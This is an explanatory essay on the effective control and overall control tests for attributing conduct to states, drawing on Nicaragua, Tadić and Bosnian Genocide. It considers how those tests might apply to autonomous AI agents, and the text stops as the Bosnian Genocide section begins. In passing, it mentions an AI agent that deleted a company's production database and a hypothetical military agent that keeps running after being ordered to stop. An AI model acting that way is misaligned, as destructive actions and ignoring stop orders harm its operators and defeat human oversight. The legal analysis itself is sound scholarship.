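# Effective control tests in international law, applied to autonomous AI agents

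## What is an attribution test, and why apply one to AI agents?

In international law, an attribution test is a rule for deciding whether what a person or group did counts as the act of a state. Lawyers need such rules because a state is an abstraction and can act only through people, such as soldiers, ministers, judges, customs officers and sometimes contractors. Most people act for themselves most of the time, and it would make no sense to hold France responsible for every burglary that a French citizen commits abroad. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court that hears disputes between states, adopted a standard definition of attribution: "the operation of attaching a given action or omission to a State".

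Attributing an act to a state is straightforward when a soldier on duty commits it, but much harder when a proxy does. A proxy is a person or group outside the state that acts for it or with its support, such as a rebel force that a foreign government arms and pays. International courts developed the control tests for proxies. The two best known are "effective control", from the International Court of Justice (ICJ), and the looser "overall control", from the tribunal for the wars in the former Yugoslavia.

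Legal scholars have begun to apply the same vocabulary to AI agents, software systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. No international court has ruled on an AI agent, so for now any conclusion about them extends rules that lawyers wrote with human beings in mind.

### Attribution and breach

The rules of attribution form one chapter of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law, finished in 2001. States' obligations, such as not attacking a neighbour or torturing people, come from treaties and custom. The Articles set out when a state has broken an obligation and what it then owes.

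Under Article 2, conduct is an internationally wrongful act if it is attributable to a state and breaches an obligation of that state. Either element can be present without the other. When a consular clerk stamps a visa, the act is attributable to the state but breaches no obligation. A criminal gang that locks up a foreign hospital's computers does serious harm, but the attack cannot be attributed to a state without some link to a government.

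Article 2 does not mention harm, and the ICJ treated the omission as deliberate. In its climate opinion, the court held that a state is responsible for a wrongful act attributable to it, whether or not the act causes damage. Causation matters at the reparation stage, where a claimant must show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the wrongful act and the injury. The court also held that the wrongful act is the breach of duties that protect the climate, not the emission of greenhouse gases in itself. By the same logic, releasing an AI agent onto the internet would not in itself be wrongful, and a claimant would have to identify the obligation that the state breached.

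States will surely argue that nobody could have predicted what the system did, and this order of steps affects that argument. Marques (2026), in *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace*, treats foreseeability as central and holds a state that deploys an AI cyber tool responsible for the reasonably foreseeable consequences, including those it never intended. That may well be right about particular obligations, or about how much a state must pay. But the attribution articles do not require foreseeability, so an act of the state remains attributable to it even if nobody could have predicted the outcome.

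Articles 4 to 11 set out the links that count. Six of them matter here:

- Article 4: the conduct of an organ, meaning a person or body that is part of the state, such as an army or a ministry, is the state's conduct.
- Article 5: so is the conduct of an outside body that the state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority (a private firm that runs a prison, for instance), while it exercises that authority.
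- Article 6: when one state places an organ at another's disposal, and the organ exercises the borrowing state's authority, its conduct belongs to the borrower.
- Article 7: an organ or an empowered body still commits the state when it exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, as long as it acts in its official capacity.
- Article 8: the conduct of a private person or group is the state's if they act on its instructions, or under its direction or control, in carrying out that conduct.
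- Article 11: private conduct becomes the state's to the extent that the state acknowledges and adopts it as its own.

(Articles 9 and 10 deal with rarer situations: people who take over public functions where the government has collapsed, and rebels who win.)

*The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) gives a cyber example of Article 7. A military cyber officer, acting without authorisation, uses official infrastructure to disable another state's power grid. The officer's state is still responsible, because otherwise any government could avoid responsibility by citing its own rules. If the same officer breaks into a system purely for private profit, the act is personal and Article 4 does not cover it.

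Article 7 applies to state organs and to the empowered bodies covered by Article 5, but its text does not mention the private groups covered by Article 8. If an AI agent strays from its instructions, its conduct is therefore likely to be harder to attribute to the state when a proxy runs the agent than when an army does.

The control tests fall mainly under Article 8. Under a stricter test, complete dependence, the law treats a group with no official status as a state organ under Article 4 if the group is wholly the state's instrument. Chen and colleagues imagine a government that sets up a joint team of officials and a private security company to manage a cyber emergency, and keeps full authority over everything the team does. The team could count as an organ even if no domestic law recognised it.

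A state can also be held responsible without attributing the private act to it. States owe duties of due diligence, which require them to take reasonable steps to prevent harm from their territory or from actors they can influence. In the climate opinion, the ICJ explained that when a state fails to regulate private polluters, the relevant conduct is the state's own failure, so a court need not decide whether the polluters' acts were also the state's. Similarly, a government might breach its own duty by ignoring a dangerous AI agent that a local company runs, even if the agent's acts are not attributed to the government.

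### How firm the rules are

Although the Articles are not a treaty, they carry weight because most of them reflect customary international law, the binding rules that arise from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. Chen and colleagues consider Articles 4 to 11 customary law and cite the practice of courts as evidence. A UN compilation lists 392 references to the Articles in 163 cases between 2001 and January 2016, and the 2025 update added 88 more decisions.

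Governments have disagreed for more than two decades about whether to turn the articles into a treaty. The United Nations' *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*, a summary of the autumn 2025 debate in the General Assembly's legal committee, reports that some delegations wanted a convention for legal certainty, while others feared that negotiators would undo a text that courts already use. The Assembly will next consider the question in 2028, so this process will not produce a treaty clause on AI agents soon. Article 55 allows special rules for particular fields, which could in principle include rules of attribution. According to Chen and colleagues, it is still disputed whether any such rules exist for cyber operations.

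Some scholars doubt that the existing law of state responsibility can deal with contemporary conflicts. Allinson (2026), in *State Responsibility in Crisis*, describes a body of law that grew out of disputes between two states, with identifiable actors, discrete wrongful acts and familiar chains of cause and effect. Contemporary conflicts involve coalitions, contractors, proxies, cyber operations and AI-supported systems. This description is fair, but the rules still give a fairly direct answer for some cases involving AI agents, such as an army's own operations.

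### Legal, technical and political attribution

People who work on cyber security use "attribution" in another sense, which is easy to confuse with the legal one. Suppose a city loses power and engineers find malicious code in the grid operator's control system. Investigators trace the code, the servers it came through and the intruders' methods. Chen and colleagues call this technical attribution. A minister may then publicly name a foreign government, often based on intelligence that the public never sees. This is political attribution. Legal attribution, governed by Articles 4 to 11, means determining whether the intruders stood in one of the listed relationships to the state.

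Technical findings are evidence for legal attribution but cannot replace it. A court may know that an attack came from a building in a certain capital without knowing whether the people inside were officers, contractors or students. A minister's accusation also cannot justify countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps that an injured state may take to make a wrongdoer comply. Countermeasures require an actual wrongful act that is attributable to the target state. Legal attribution also bears on self-defence, so a mistake can have consequences well beyond a courtroom.

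With an AI agent, the gap between the technical and legal answers could be wide. Investigators might recover a complete log of the agent's commands and identify the model and the rented server, but still not know who set the goal or what connection that person had to any government. Chen and colleagues warn that automated systems can obscure the human agency on which state responsibility has traditionally rested. Part of the difficulty is missing evidence, which better logs and account records could ease. The rest is the legal question of how to treat the agent itself.

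### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps and uses tools or networks without a human approving each step. It can send a message or make a payment itself, whereas a language model that only produces text relies on its reader to act. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) gives OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, as an early example. Operator typed, clicked and scrolled in a web browser to order groceries, reserve restaurant tables and book flights.

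A traveller tells an AI agent to find a way to Lisbon by noon on Friday for under 300 euros. The agent searches several sites, chooses a flight with a connection in Madrid, fills in the passport details and pays. The traveller chose the destination, deadline and budget, but never approved the airline or the stopover. Giving an agent a goal and letting it choose the means is called delegation. If a travel company offers the service, that company is the deployer, because it puts the agent to work. The traveller is the user, and the firm that built the system is the developer.

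Broader goals leave more unspecified. Kolt discusses an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves open whether the agent may use any platform it likes, whether and how often it must come back for consent, and whether it may hand parts of the job to other agents. Yet the person who gave it would presumably object to some ways of carrying it out. A military or intelligence service that tells an agent to "find a way into that network" leaves similar questions open, and the agent's choices could affect a foreign hospital or power station.

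An AI agent can do damage without any hostile purpose of its own. An analysis in Just Security points out that an agent that writes and runs code can introduce a security hole by mistake, and that a malicious actor can use the same ability to build malware. The business press has reported that one agent deleted a company's entire production database. According to Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns*, a report from the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, found no case law that settles who is responsible for such harm.

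The word "agent" can mislead a lawyer. In the common law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on another's behalf and under their control. Software does not agree to anything in that sense. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* explains that in most countries software also has no legal personality. It cannot own property, make a contract in its own right or be liable, so liability has to fall on a recognised person. This is the position in domestic law. International courts have not had occasion to rule on the point, but the Articles on State Responsibility point the same way, since Article 8 covers "a person or group of persons" and a program is neither.

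### Two questions about control

When an AI agent does harm across a border, the legal question is whose act it is. A court could treat the agent as equipment, like a missile or a piece of malware, and ask whether the people who launched it were organs of a state or acted under its control. Or it could treat the agent as something closer to a proxy and ask whether the state controlled the agent itself. The first approach fits the wording of the Articles better. The second is appealing because an AI agent, like a hired militia but unlike a missile, can choose how to pursue a loosely worded goal.

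The tests might also serve a purpose that no court intended, which is to define when humans control an AI agent. Engineers and regulators want to know when humans have lost that control, meaning that the system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. International judges have spent decades on a problem that looks similar, which is how much one party must direct another, distant and partly independent party before it counts as controlling it.

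Whether anyone controls an agent and whether its conduct is attributable to a state are separate questions. If an army's cyber unit launches an agent to map a foreign network, the agent might shut down a power grid and keep running after the unit orders it to stop. No human controls the agent any longer, but the operation was the conduct of a state organ, and on the reasoning behind Article 7 the state could not avoid attribution by showing that the shutdown went against orders. No court has decided such a case, but the text seems to support this result. Article 11 separates the two questions even more sharply. If students send an agent into a foreign ministry's archive and their government later adopts the raid as its own, the raid becomes the state's act even though the state had no control over it at the time.

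The reverse case is more common. Suppose a company's staff watch every step their agent takes and can halt it within a second. Human control is about as strong as it can be, but the agent's conduct is not an act of a state without some link to a government.

The legal scholar Jaemin Lee considers state responsibility for AI unsettled. According to a 2024 note on Verfassungsblog, Lee argues that increasingly autonomous systems may one day exceed human control, and that it would then be problematic to hold responsible an owner who neither knew of their actions nor controlled them. The note argues that the existing Articles can deal with both current and future systems. Its argument looks stronger for a state's own organs, because attribution there never depended on control over the particular act.

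Lee's worry has more force under Article 8, where control is one of the conditions of attribution. If a state funds a private group that launches an agent nobody can steer, the state could plausibly deny that it controlled what the agent did. But a court would ask whether a particular state directed or controlled past conduct. The people trying to shut the agent down need to know whether anyone can still stop it, which the judges who wrote the control tests had no reason to consider.

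## What does the International Court of Justice mean by effective control?

The effective control test comes from one sentence in the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States. The United States had armed and paid the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua accused the contras of murdering, torturing and kidnapping civilians, and argued that these crimes were acts of the United States. The court said Nicaragua would have to prove that the United States "had effective control of the military or paramilitary operations" in which the crimes took place, and found that it had not done so.

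The court never defined "effective control", so the best guide to its meaning is how the judges applied it to the facts in Nicaragua v. United States. They found that extensive American support for the contras was not enough to make the United States responsible for the contras' acts, but they held it directly responsible for a smaller set of operations in the same war.

### What the United States did for the contras

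In July 1979 the government of President Anastasio Somoza fell and the left-wing Sandinistas took power. Members of Somoza's National Guard fled to Honduras and raided back across the border. A Nicaraguan minister told the court that these early bands mostly rustled cattle and killed some civilians near the border. The CIA became involved in 1981 and arranged mergers that brought the bands into the Nicaraguan Democratic Force, or FDN. A second contra group, ARDE, fought from Costa Rica, and Nicaragua did not allege that the United States had helped to form it. The press reported that the contras had 500 men in December 1981 and 12,000 in November 1983.

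The International Court of Justice (1986) took much of its detail from a sworn statement by Edgar Chamorro, a former political leader of the FDN. According to Chamorro, the CIA offered the ex-guardsmen regular salaries and delivered their rifles, mortars, uniforms, boots and radios. Argentine officers on the CIA's payroll trained them at first, and the agency's own staff gradually took over. The CIA chose or approved the FDN's name, its political leaders and its general staff. It passed on intelligence from code-breaking and satellites. It also gave tactical directions, telling the FDN not to destroy farms and crops in 1983 and to destroy them in 1984.

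The court held that US authorities had "largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organized the FDN", and that the contras had planned a number of their operations at least in close collaboration with American advisers. It did not accept that the United States had created the contras, since some armed opposition existed before any American help arrived. It also did not accept that the United States had devised all their strategy and tactics.

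On strategy, Nicaragua argued that the United States must have decided when each contra offensive began, because new American funding preceded every one. The court agreed that an offensive might have to wait for funds, but said it did not follow that the United States had released each sum to start a particular offensive, or had planned the offensive that came next.

### Complete dependence

The court first considered whether to treat the contras as an organ of the United States, although no American law gave them that status. The test was how dependent the contras were on the United States and how much control it had over them. If Nicaragua had won on this point, the contras' offences would have counted as American acts, like those of any force under US command, and Nicaragua would not have needed to show who directed each raid.

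Congress cut off military aid to the contras from 1 October 1984, but they kept fighting, which was a rough test of how much they depended on the United States. The International Court of Justice concluded that American help had been crucial to the contras but that the evidence did not show they depended on it completely. It added that they had been completely dependent in the early years.

That concession was not enough for Nicaragua to win, even for the crimes of those years, because the court reasoned that dependence gives a patron only the potential for control. The intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives had reported in May 1983 that the contras were an independent force and that the only control the United States could exercise over them was to stop the aid. The judges thought this assessment paradoxically pointed to the potential for control, since a patron that can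 cut off a force's aid can usually also command it. But they required proof that the United States had used this leverage, and they found no clear evidence that it had exercised the necessary control "in all fields".

Complete dependence therefore has two parts. The group must be unable to operate without the state, and the state must actually run it across the whole range of its activities. On the court's findings, the contras met the first condition for a time and Nicaragua never proved the second. (The same gap between being able to stop something and running it matters for AI agents, because a deployer may have an off switch and never touch it.)

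Even the CIA's role in choosing the leaders did not change the result. The court treated it as one sign of partial dependency, along with the training, the planning of operations and the choice of targets, but said it could not establish the extent of that dependency.

In its 1986 judgment, the court separated the organ question from the control question less clearly than most later accounts suggest. It asked in a single sentence whether the contras were equivalent to an organ of the United States or were acting on its behalf. The sequence of organ first and control second comes largely from the court's 2007 Bosnian Genocide judgment.

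### Effective control of an operation

A group that keeps some independence can still carry out a particular operation for a state. On this question, the court considered the American role in financing, organising, training, supplying and equipping the contras, selecting their targets and planning "the whole of its operation". It found this role insufficient in itself, even if it was "preponderant or decisive". General control over a highly dependent force would not be enough either, because it would not show that the United States had "directed or enforced" the crimes.

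The court reasoned that the contras could well have committed such acts without American control. A fighter could shoot a prisoner on his own initiative even if the CIA had bought his rifle, trained him and helped to choose the village. That support would have made the killing easier, but it would not establish who was running the raid when he fired.

The state must have had effective control of the operation in which the violation occurred. Kubo Mačák, in *Decoding Article 8 of the International Law Commission’s Articles on State Responsibility*, stresses that an operation is broader than the individual wrongful act. If a government runs a raid from start to finish and the raiders shoot prisoners during it, the government cannot avoid responsibility by showing that it never ordered the shooting. An operation is also much narrower than the organisation, so running one raid in March does not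 make a state responsible for a massacre by the same group in June.

It is harder to say how much control over the operation is enough. Mačák argues that the state must take part in planning the operations, choosing the targets and supporting the fighters throughout. Mačák also borrows a formula from the lawyer Stefan Talmon, under which the state must be able to control how the operation begins, proceeds and ends.

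Talmon's formula is the more useful of the two. Mačák's list is hard to reconcile with the judgment, because it draws on a paragraph about how dependent the contras were, and three paragraphs later the court holds that even a decisive share in planning and target selection is not enough on its own. Perhaps the list and the judgment are consistent if the court meant planning the campaign as a whole, while the test concerns a state's control over one operation as it unfolds, but the court does not make this distinction explicit.

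Nicaragua's evidence was insufficient on either reading. Nicaragua had listed kidnappings, rapes and murders from December 1981 to the end of 1984, but it had not shown that American officers were running the operations in which these crimes happened. It appeared to accept that, apart from some attacks on ports and similar targets, the contras had operated alone on Nicaraguan soil while US trainers and advisers stayed across the border or in international waters. The court held that the contras remained responsible for their own acts. It did not decide whether they had committed the crimes, because this ruling made that unnecessary.

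Mačák calls the test a very high bar, and the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal refused to follow it in the Tadić case in 1999.

### The mines and the speedboats

The same judges found it easier to attribute a different set of operations to the United States. The CIA employed people from other Latin American countries, whom it called "Unilaterally Controlled Latino Assets", or UCLAs. In early 1984, mines in and around several Nicaraguan ports damaged ships, including a Dutch dredger and a Soviet tanker. Nicaragua claimed that the mines had destroyed or damaged twelve vessels, killed two people and wounded fourteen.

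The International Court of Justice found that the US president had authorised a government agency to lay mines, and that people paid by the agency had laid them on its instructions, with US agents supervising and providing logistic support. The contras had appeared to be responsible. President Reagan said in a television interview that Nicaraguan rebels had planted the mines. Chamorro stated that a CIA official had told him to announce over a clandestine radio station that the FDN had mined the harbours, though it had played no part.

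It reached a similar conclusion about seven other incidents. In one of them, on 10 October 1983, attackers struck the port of Corinto by air and sea, destroyed five oil storage tanks and forced large numbers of residents to leave. In general, the CIA provided a "mother ship", the US administration supplied speedboats, guns and ammunition, and UCLAs carried out the attacks while US nationals helped to plan, direct and support them. The court attributed the attacks to the United States even though Nicaragua had not proved that any American soldier took a direct part.

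The court rejected another item on Nicaragua's list, an attack by a Cessna on Managua's international airport on 8 September 1983. ARDE claimed responsibility and, according to a press report, had bought the plane from the CIA. But the court had no evidence that the CIA had planned the attack or that any US personnel or UCLAs had taken part. Likewise, it did not count supply flights by the contras as American violations of Nicaraguan airspace, although the Americans had provided the aircraft.

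The court did not use the words "effective control" about the UCLAs. It dealt with them before the contras, as part of the "direct action" of the United States. According to Mačák, Lindsey Cameron and Vincent Chetail read the judgment as finding that the UCLAs were under effective control, an interpretation he describes as novel. The court referred to people in an agency's pay and acting on its instructions, which seems closer to the simpler idea that a state acts when it hires someone to do a specific job. On either reading, the mining is an example of successful proof, because the court could identify the operation, its authorisation, and who paid and supervised the people who carried it out.

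### What the United States still answered for

The International Court of Justice did not attribute the contras' crimes to the United States, but Nicaragua still won much of its case because the United States remained responsible for its own conduct. The Court rejected the American plea of collective self-defence and held that arming and training the contras breached the rule against the use of force. Merely funding them was not a use of force, but it was an unlawful intervention in Nicaragua's affairs.

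The court also held that, by issuing a manual on psychological warfare, the United States had encouraged the contras to violate humanitarian law. The CIA gave the manual to the FDN in 1983. It advised "neutralizing" selected judges, police officers and officials in front of an assembled population. Chamorro said that he had two of the worst passages torn out of about 2,000 copies and replaced. The House committee found that the CIA had produced the manual without adequate supervision and blamed negligence, but this did not change the court's conclusion.

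Foreseeability mattered in deciding whether the encouragement was unlawful. The judges asked whether the people who received the manual were likely to commit such acts, and noted that those who issued it already knew of allegations of contra atrocities. They did not use that knowledge to attribute the atrocities themselves to the state. A state can foresee a proxy's crimes, and break its own obligations by encouraging them, without the crimes becoming its own acts.

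### Three routes in Article 8

The International Law Commission turned this case law into a general rule in 2001. Article 8 accepts three links between a state and a private group: instructions, direction and control. The link must exist "in carrying out the conduct", so a generally friendly relationship does not count. The group does not need a legal form, and domestic law does not have to recognise its tie to the state.

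Mačák traces the wording through three drafts. In 1974 Roberto Ago, who was then guiding the Commission's work, proposed to cover only people acting "on behalf of" a state, meaning those it had actually appointed to carry out a task. In 1998 his successor, James Crawford, proposed "on the instructions of, or under the direction and control of". He wanted to bring the text into line with the Nicaragua judgment, and he observed that an express instruction is very hard to prove in an obviously unlawful operation. The Commission's drafting committee then changed "and" to "or" so that the text would not require both direction and control.

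The official commentary confirms that instructions, direction and control are alternatives and that a claimant need establish only one. Yet elsewhere it treats direction and control as a single idea, as Crawford did in his own writing. Antonio Cassese, who sat on the Tadić appeal, instead grouped direction with instructions. Mačák argues that each of the three words has its own meaning. The drafting history is good evidence that a claimant need not prove direction and control together, but weaker evidence that direction has a separate meaning. Mačák concedes that neither scholars nor courts have settled what that meaning is.

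Instructions are the simplest way to attribute a group's conduct to a state, because one order can be enough. In *Scenario 08*, by the Tallinn-based cyber defence centre CCDCOE, a state orders and pays a hacking group to issue fraudulent digital certificates, the credentials that computers use to verify identities. The group subordinates itself to the state by accepting the order, and its conduct is then attributed to the state.

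Neither shared aims nor a general call to action amounts to instructions. During the Iranian revolution, Ayatollah Khomeini urged young Iranians to step up their attacks on the United States. The ICJ held in 1980 that this did not authorise the specific operation of seizing the American embassy in Tehran. Mačák accepts that a state need not specify every detail, but warns that a state that gives deliberately vague orders runs the risk that its proxies will read them broadly. Even loosely worded instructions must show that the state meant to authorise the unlawful conduct.

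Mačák understands direction as a continuing relationship in which the state guides a subordinate group without necessarily giving an explicit order for each act. Threats or inducements can be evidence of direction. Mačák uses the example of Stuxnet, the computer worm that reportedly destroyed about a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Reports suggested that separate teams, some from organisations involved in cyber crime, wrote pieces of the code, probably without knowing what the whole was for. Managing such teams would have been more continuous than a single instruction but too distant to count as control. This reading is plausible, but it relies on press accounts that no government has officially confirmed, so the example explains the concept without proving that a court would adopt it.

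Mačák applies the Nicaragua test for control. Official patronage of a criminal hacking group would not meet this test, nor would government funding and training for universities that allegedly take part in cyber attacks.

At least one state, Brazil, has applied the Article 8 test to new technology without asking for a looser one. Its 2021 statement, quoted by CCDCOE, repeats the article's wording for cyber operations.

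### When a proxy exceeds its instructions

When a hired group does more than the state asked, whether the state is responsible depends on how it was connected to the group. This rule comes from the commentary to Article 8, because Article 7 does not cover private groups.

Under the commentary, if the connection consists of instructions, attribution depends on whether the unauthorised conduct was really incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. A state that gives lawful instructions does not generally take on the risk that the group will carry them out unlawfully. For example, a ministry might pay a private crew to photograph a foreign naval base from a fishing boat. The crew crosses into closed waters for a better angle, then robs a yacht on the way home. The trespass is arguably incidental to the job, but the robbery clearly is not. In Mačák's cyber example, a state hires a company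 to look for weaknesses in government networks, and the company's employees use their access to attack another country. The attack falls outside the task, so it is not attributable to the state.

However, if the state had effective control of the operation, the group's conduct is still attributable to it even if the group ignored particular instructions, according to the commentary. This follows from the meaning of control, since a state that is running an operation has taken charge of more than what it originally ordered.

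The drafters of the commentary that the United Nations published with the Articles seem to have used "incidental" in two senses. The passage on direction and control requires the conduct to be an integral part of the operation. It excludes conduct that was only "incidentally or peripherally associated" with the operation and had escaped the state's control, so the word seems to mean something on the margins of an operation. The passage on exceeding instructions includes conduct that was incidental to the mission, apparently meaning something that goes with doing the job. A court would have to ask how closely the act served the task rather than rely on the word. The commentary gives no measure for that, and the same uncertainty would arise if a proxy's AI agent strayed from its orders.

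### Applying the test to new facts

Much of Nicaragua's difficulty lay in proving its case, even though the United States withdrew before the merits stage. Nobody was there to cross-examine Nicaragua's witnesses, so the judges questioned them at length, and they did not presume that Nicaragua was right. The International Court of Justice gave most credit to disinterested witnesses and to statements that went against the speaker's own side. It treated ministers' other statements with great reserve and gave little weight to hearsay.

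Nine days after the Corinto raid, a reporter asked President Reagan about the CIA's role, and he defended covert action but declined to comment on specific operations. Under these rules, the court took his answer as an admission that the United States had something to do with the attack, though not necessarily that its personnel were directly involved. The court also refused to attribute a second manual, a guide to simple sabotage, because only newspaper reports linked it to the CIA.

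With those standards of proof in mind, the questions run in this order:

1. Which act is at issue, and in which operation did it happen? The claimant needs dates, places and participants. A general record of abuses by the group is too loose.
2. Does the group have official status or governmental powers under the state's own law? Statutes and appointments can show this. If it was acting in that capacity, Articles 4, 5 and 7 govern and there is no need to prove control.
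3. If it has no such status, is it completely dependent on the state? The claimant must show that the group could not operate without the state and that the state actually ran its activities in all fields. What the group did when support stopped is strong evidence either way.
4. If it kept some autonomy, did the state instruct it to carry out this operation? Look for an order or authorisation that covers the operation, and for signs that the group accepted it, such as payment for the job.
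5. If no one can prove an order, did the state direct or effectively control the operation? Money, weapons and training are not enough. Useful evidence would show officials starting the operation, supervising it and deciding how it should proceed or end, ideally through first-hand witnesses, records of communications or official admissions.
6. Did the group go beyond what the state wanted? If the state only gave instructions, compare the act with the mission. If it effectively controlled the operation, disobedience on a particular point does not break the link.
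7. If every route to attribution fails, what did the state itself do? Budgets, arms deliveries and training materials may prove a breach of its own obligations, even though the group's acts remain the group's.

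## What is overall control, and which test is the law?

A state has overall control of an organised armed group if it finances or equips the group and also helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military activity. The group's acts then count as the state's, even without proof that the state ran the particular operation in which a crime took place. The appeals judges of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, or ICTY (1999), set out this test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of crimes against non-Serb civilians.

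Effective control, however, is still the law for state responsibility. The leading authority is the International Court of Justice's *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007), usually called the Bosnian Genocide judgment. The court held that overall control was too broad a basis for making a state responsible, but accepted that it might be suitable for deciding whether a war is international. The tribunal had needed a test for that question, and international criminal judges still use overall control to answer it.

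### Why a criminal tribunal needed a control test

The tribunal tried individuals and had no power to hold a state responsible, but it had to address control because prosecutors had charged Tadić with grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, the 1949 treaties that protect the victims of war. On the tribunal's reading of its statute, a grave breach could occur only in an international war, and only against people whom the Conventions protected. Civilians were generally protected if they were in the hands of a state whose nationality they did not hold. A war between a government and rebels on its own territory is normally internal, so if the Bosnian Serbs were fighting only for themselves, the charge would fail.

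The Yugoslav army fought in Bosnia until it formally withdrew on 19 May 1992. The Bosnian Serb soldiers and equipment it left behind became a nominally separate Bosnian Serb army. Five days after the withdrawal, Serb forces attacked the town of Kozarac. They held non-Serb civilians in several prison facilities, according to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Duško Tadić*. The trial judges applied the Nicaragua test to the period after 19 May, found that Yugoslavia lacked effective control of the Bosnian Serb army, and acquitted Tadić of grave breaches.

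On appeal, the prosecution proposed a much weaker test, which required only a "demonstrable link" between the Bosnian Serb army and Yugoslavia. It argued that applying the law of state responsibility would lead to absurd results. The defence wanted the judges to keep the effective control test, but conceded that the facts would satisfy the prosecution's test.

The appeals judges, who followed neither side's argument, started from the rule that an internal war becomes international if another state sends in troops or if some of the fighters act on that state's behalf. The Geneva rules on prisoners of war refer to militias "belonging" to a party to the conflict, and the judges took this to imply some kind of control. But they found that the law of war had no criteria for how much control was enough, so they borrowed criteria from the law of state responsibility, reasoning that the question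 in both fields is when a private person acts as a de facto organ of a state.

This step turned a question about the type of war into a general statement about when states are responsible, and the International Court of Justice later objected to that change.

### Three kinds of actor, three tests

The ICTY held that international law does not demand the same degree of control in every case. The test depends on who acted:

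- For an organised armed group, such as a militia or a rebel army, the test is overall control. Money, weapons and training are not enough without a role in organising, coordinating or planning the group's military actions. The state need not choose the targets, plan every operation or order the crime.
- For an individual, or a group without military organisation, the state must have given specific instructions to commit the act or have publicly approved it afterwards.
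- People who in fact behave as part of the state's own apparatus count as its organs, whatever their formal status and whether or not anyone instructed them.

The judges illustrated the last rule with trials held after the Second World War. A British military court had tried prisoners from the Belsen concentration camp whom the administrators had put in charge of other inmates. Menten, a civilian, wore a German uniform, served as an interpreter with a special unit in Poland and was present at its killings. Dutch judges treated him as a functionary of the enemy.

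The test is looser for organised groups because of their structure. A member of a military unit normally obeys its commander and follows its rules, so a state that controls the group as a whole has much less need to instruct each fighter. A lone saboteur has no chain of command through which a state could exert general influence, so a court has to look for an order from the state.

The tribunal also reasoned that a state with overall control of an organised group is responsible for the group's acts even when they go against the state's instructions, much as it is responsible for the acts of its own disobedient soldiers. Article 7 applies this rule only to state organs and bodies empowered to exercise governmental authority, so the tribunal's reasoning extends it to proxies.

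The tribunal also went further than the later official commentary in making states responsible for the acts of individuals. It gave the example of a private detective whom a government asks to protect a foreign diplomat, but who mistreats the diplomat instead. The judges held that the state would be responsible because it had entrusted the detective with the task. Under the 2001 commentary, the state would generally not be responsible if its instructions were lawful.

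Overall control is still a demanding test. The judges noted that some states had given bases, money or military aid to national liberation movements, including the Palestine Liberation Organization and the African National Congress. Even the governments fighting these movements had not attributed the movements' acts to their sponsors. The tribunal also wanted "more extensive and compelling evidence" when the fighting took place outside the sponsor's territory. It thought control might be easier to establish if the sponsor was a neighbour trying to enlarge its territory through the group.

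### Why the tribunal rejected the Nicaragua test

One of the ICTY's objections was that attribution rules exist to stop states from acting through private people and then disowning them. If every case required a high degree of control, a government could do this by not stating specific orders.

This objection rested partly on an unusually strict reading of Nicaragua. The tribunal took effective control to require specific instructions concerning the unlawful acts themselves. In the 1986 judgment, the court required control over the operations in which the violations occurred, which is a broader standard, and it later treated instructions and effective control as alternatives. The tribunal's description of the test it was rejecting therefore accounts for some of the difference between the two courts. The tests still differ because effective control concerns the operation, while overall control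 concerns the group.

The tribunal regarded its other objection as decisive. It held that courts and governments had in practice used a lower standard for military groups, and it relied on decisions such as these:

- In the Stephens case, a claims commission held Mexico responsible for a killing by a member of an irregular army auxiliary, without asking whether anyone had ordered it.
- In Yeager, the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal attributed to Iran the acts of revolutionary guards who forced Americans out of their home in 1979, confined them to a hotel for three days and had their money taken at the airport.
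- In Loizidou, the European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible for the policies of the authorities in northern Cyprus, because its army had "effective overall control" there.
- In Jorgić, a German court treated the Bosnian war as international because Belgrade had financed, organised and equipped the Bosnian Serb forces.

These decisions support the tribunal less firmly than it supposed. The arbitrators in Yeager relied partly on the possibility that the guards were exercising governmental authority in the absence of officials, which Article 9 now covers. The Loizidou decision was based on a large army's control of territory. The German court was classifying a war, so its decision has little bearing on state responsibility. Eatwell (2019) argues in *State Responsibility for the Unlawful Conduct of Armed Groups* that the tribunal misinterpreted and misapplied the case law it relied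 on, and that human rights courts have since moved towards effective control for attribution.

The tribunal's case was stronger on the facts of 1992. Yugoslavia kept paying the Bosnian Serb officers after the withdrawal. The two armies had identical ranks and structures, and a communications link connected their headquarters. Judge McDonald, who had dissented at trial, called the new army a legal fiction, since it had kept the officers, weapons, suppliers and mission of the old one and had changed little except its name and insignia.

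The trial judges had accepted much of this evidence but reached the opposite conclusion. They thought Yugoslavia had little need to control an army that shared its aims. The appeals judges replied that forces "of the same mind" would rarely need overriding orders from Belgrade, so it was wrong to demand proof of such orders. They added that Yugoslavia had deliberately disguised its role, and that a court that accepted the disguise would encourage other governments to disguise theirs.

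The judges also looked at what happened when the support stopped. In August 1994 Yugoslavia broke off relations with the Bosnian Serb leadership and closed the border to everything except food, clothing and medicine. The judges found that the Bosnian Serbs soon had little choice but to submit. At the Dayton peace talks in 1995, President Slobodan Milošević of Serbia led a joint delegation and had the casting vote. The contras, by contrast, had kept fighting after Congress cut off their military aid. The judges concluded that Yugoslavia had overall control in 1992 and that the war had remained international. The ICTY's press release on the judgment, *Tadic Case* (1999), records guilty findings on nine additional counts.

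### The answer in the Bosnian Genocide case

Bosnia had brought its own case against Yugoslavia in 1993, and the court ruled in 2007, with Serbia as the respondent. The case concerned only genocide, and the court found that Bosnia had proved it only at Srebrenica.

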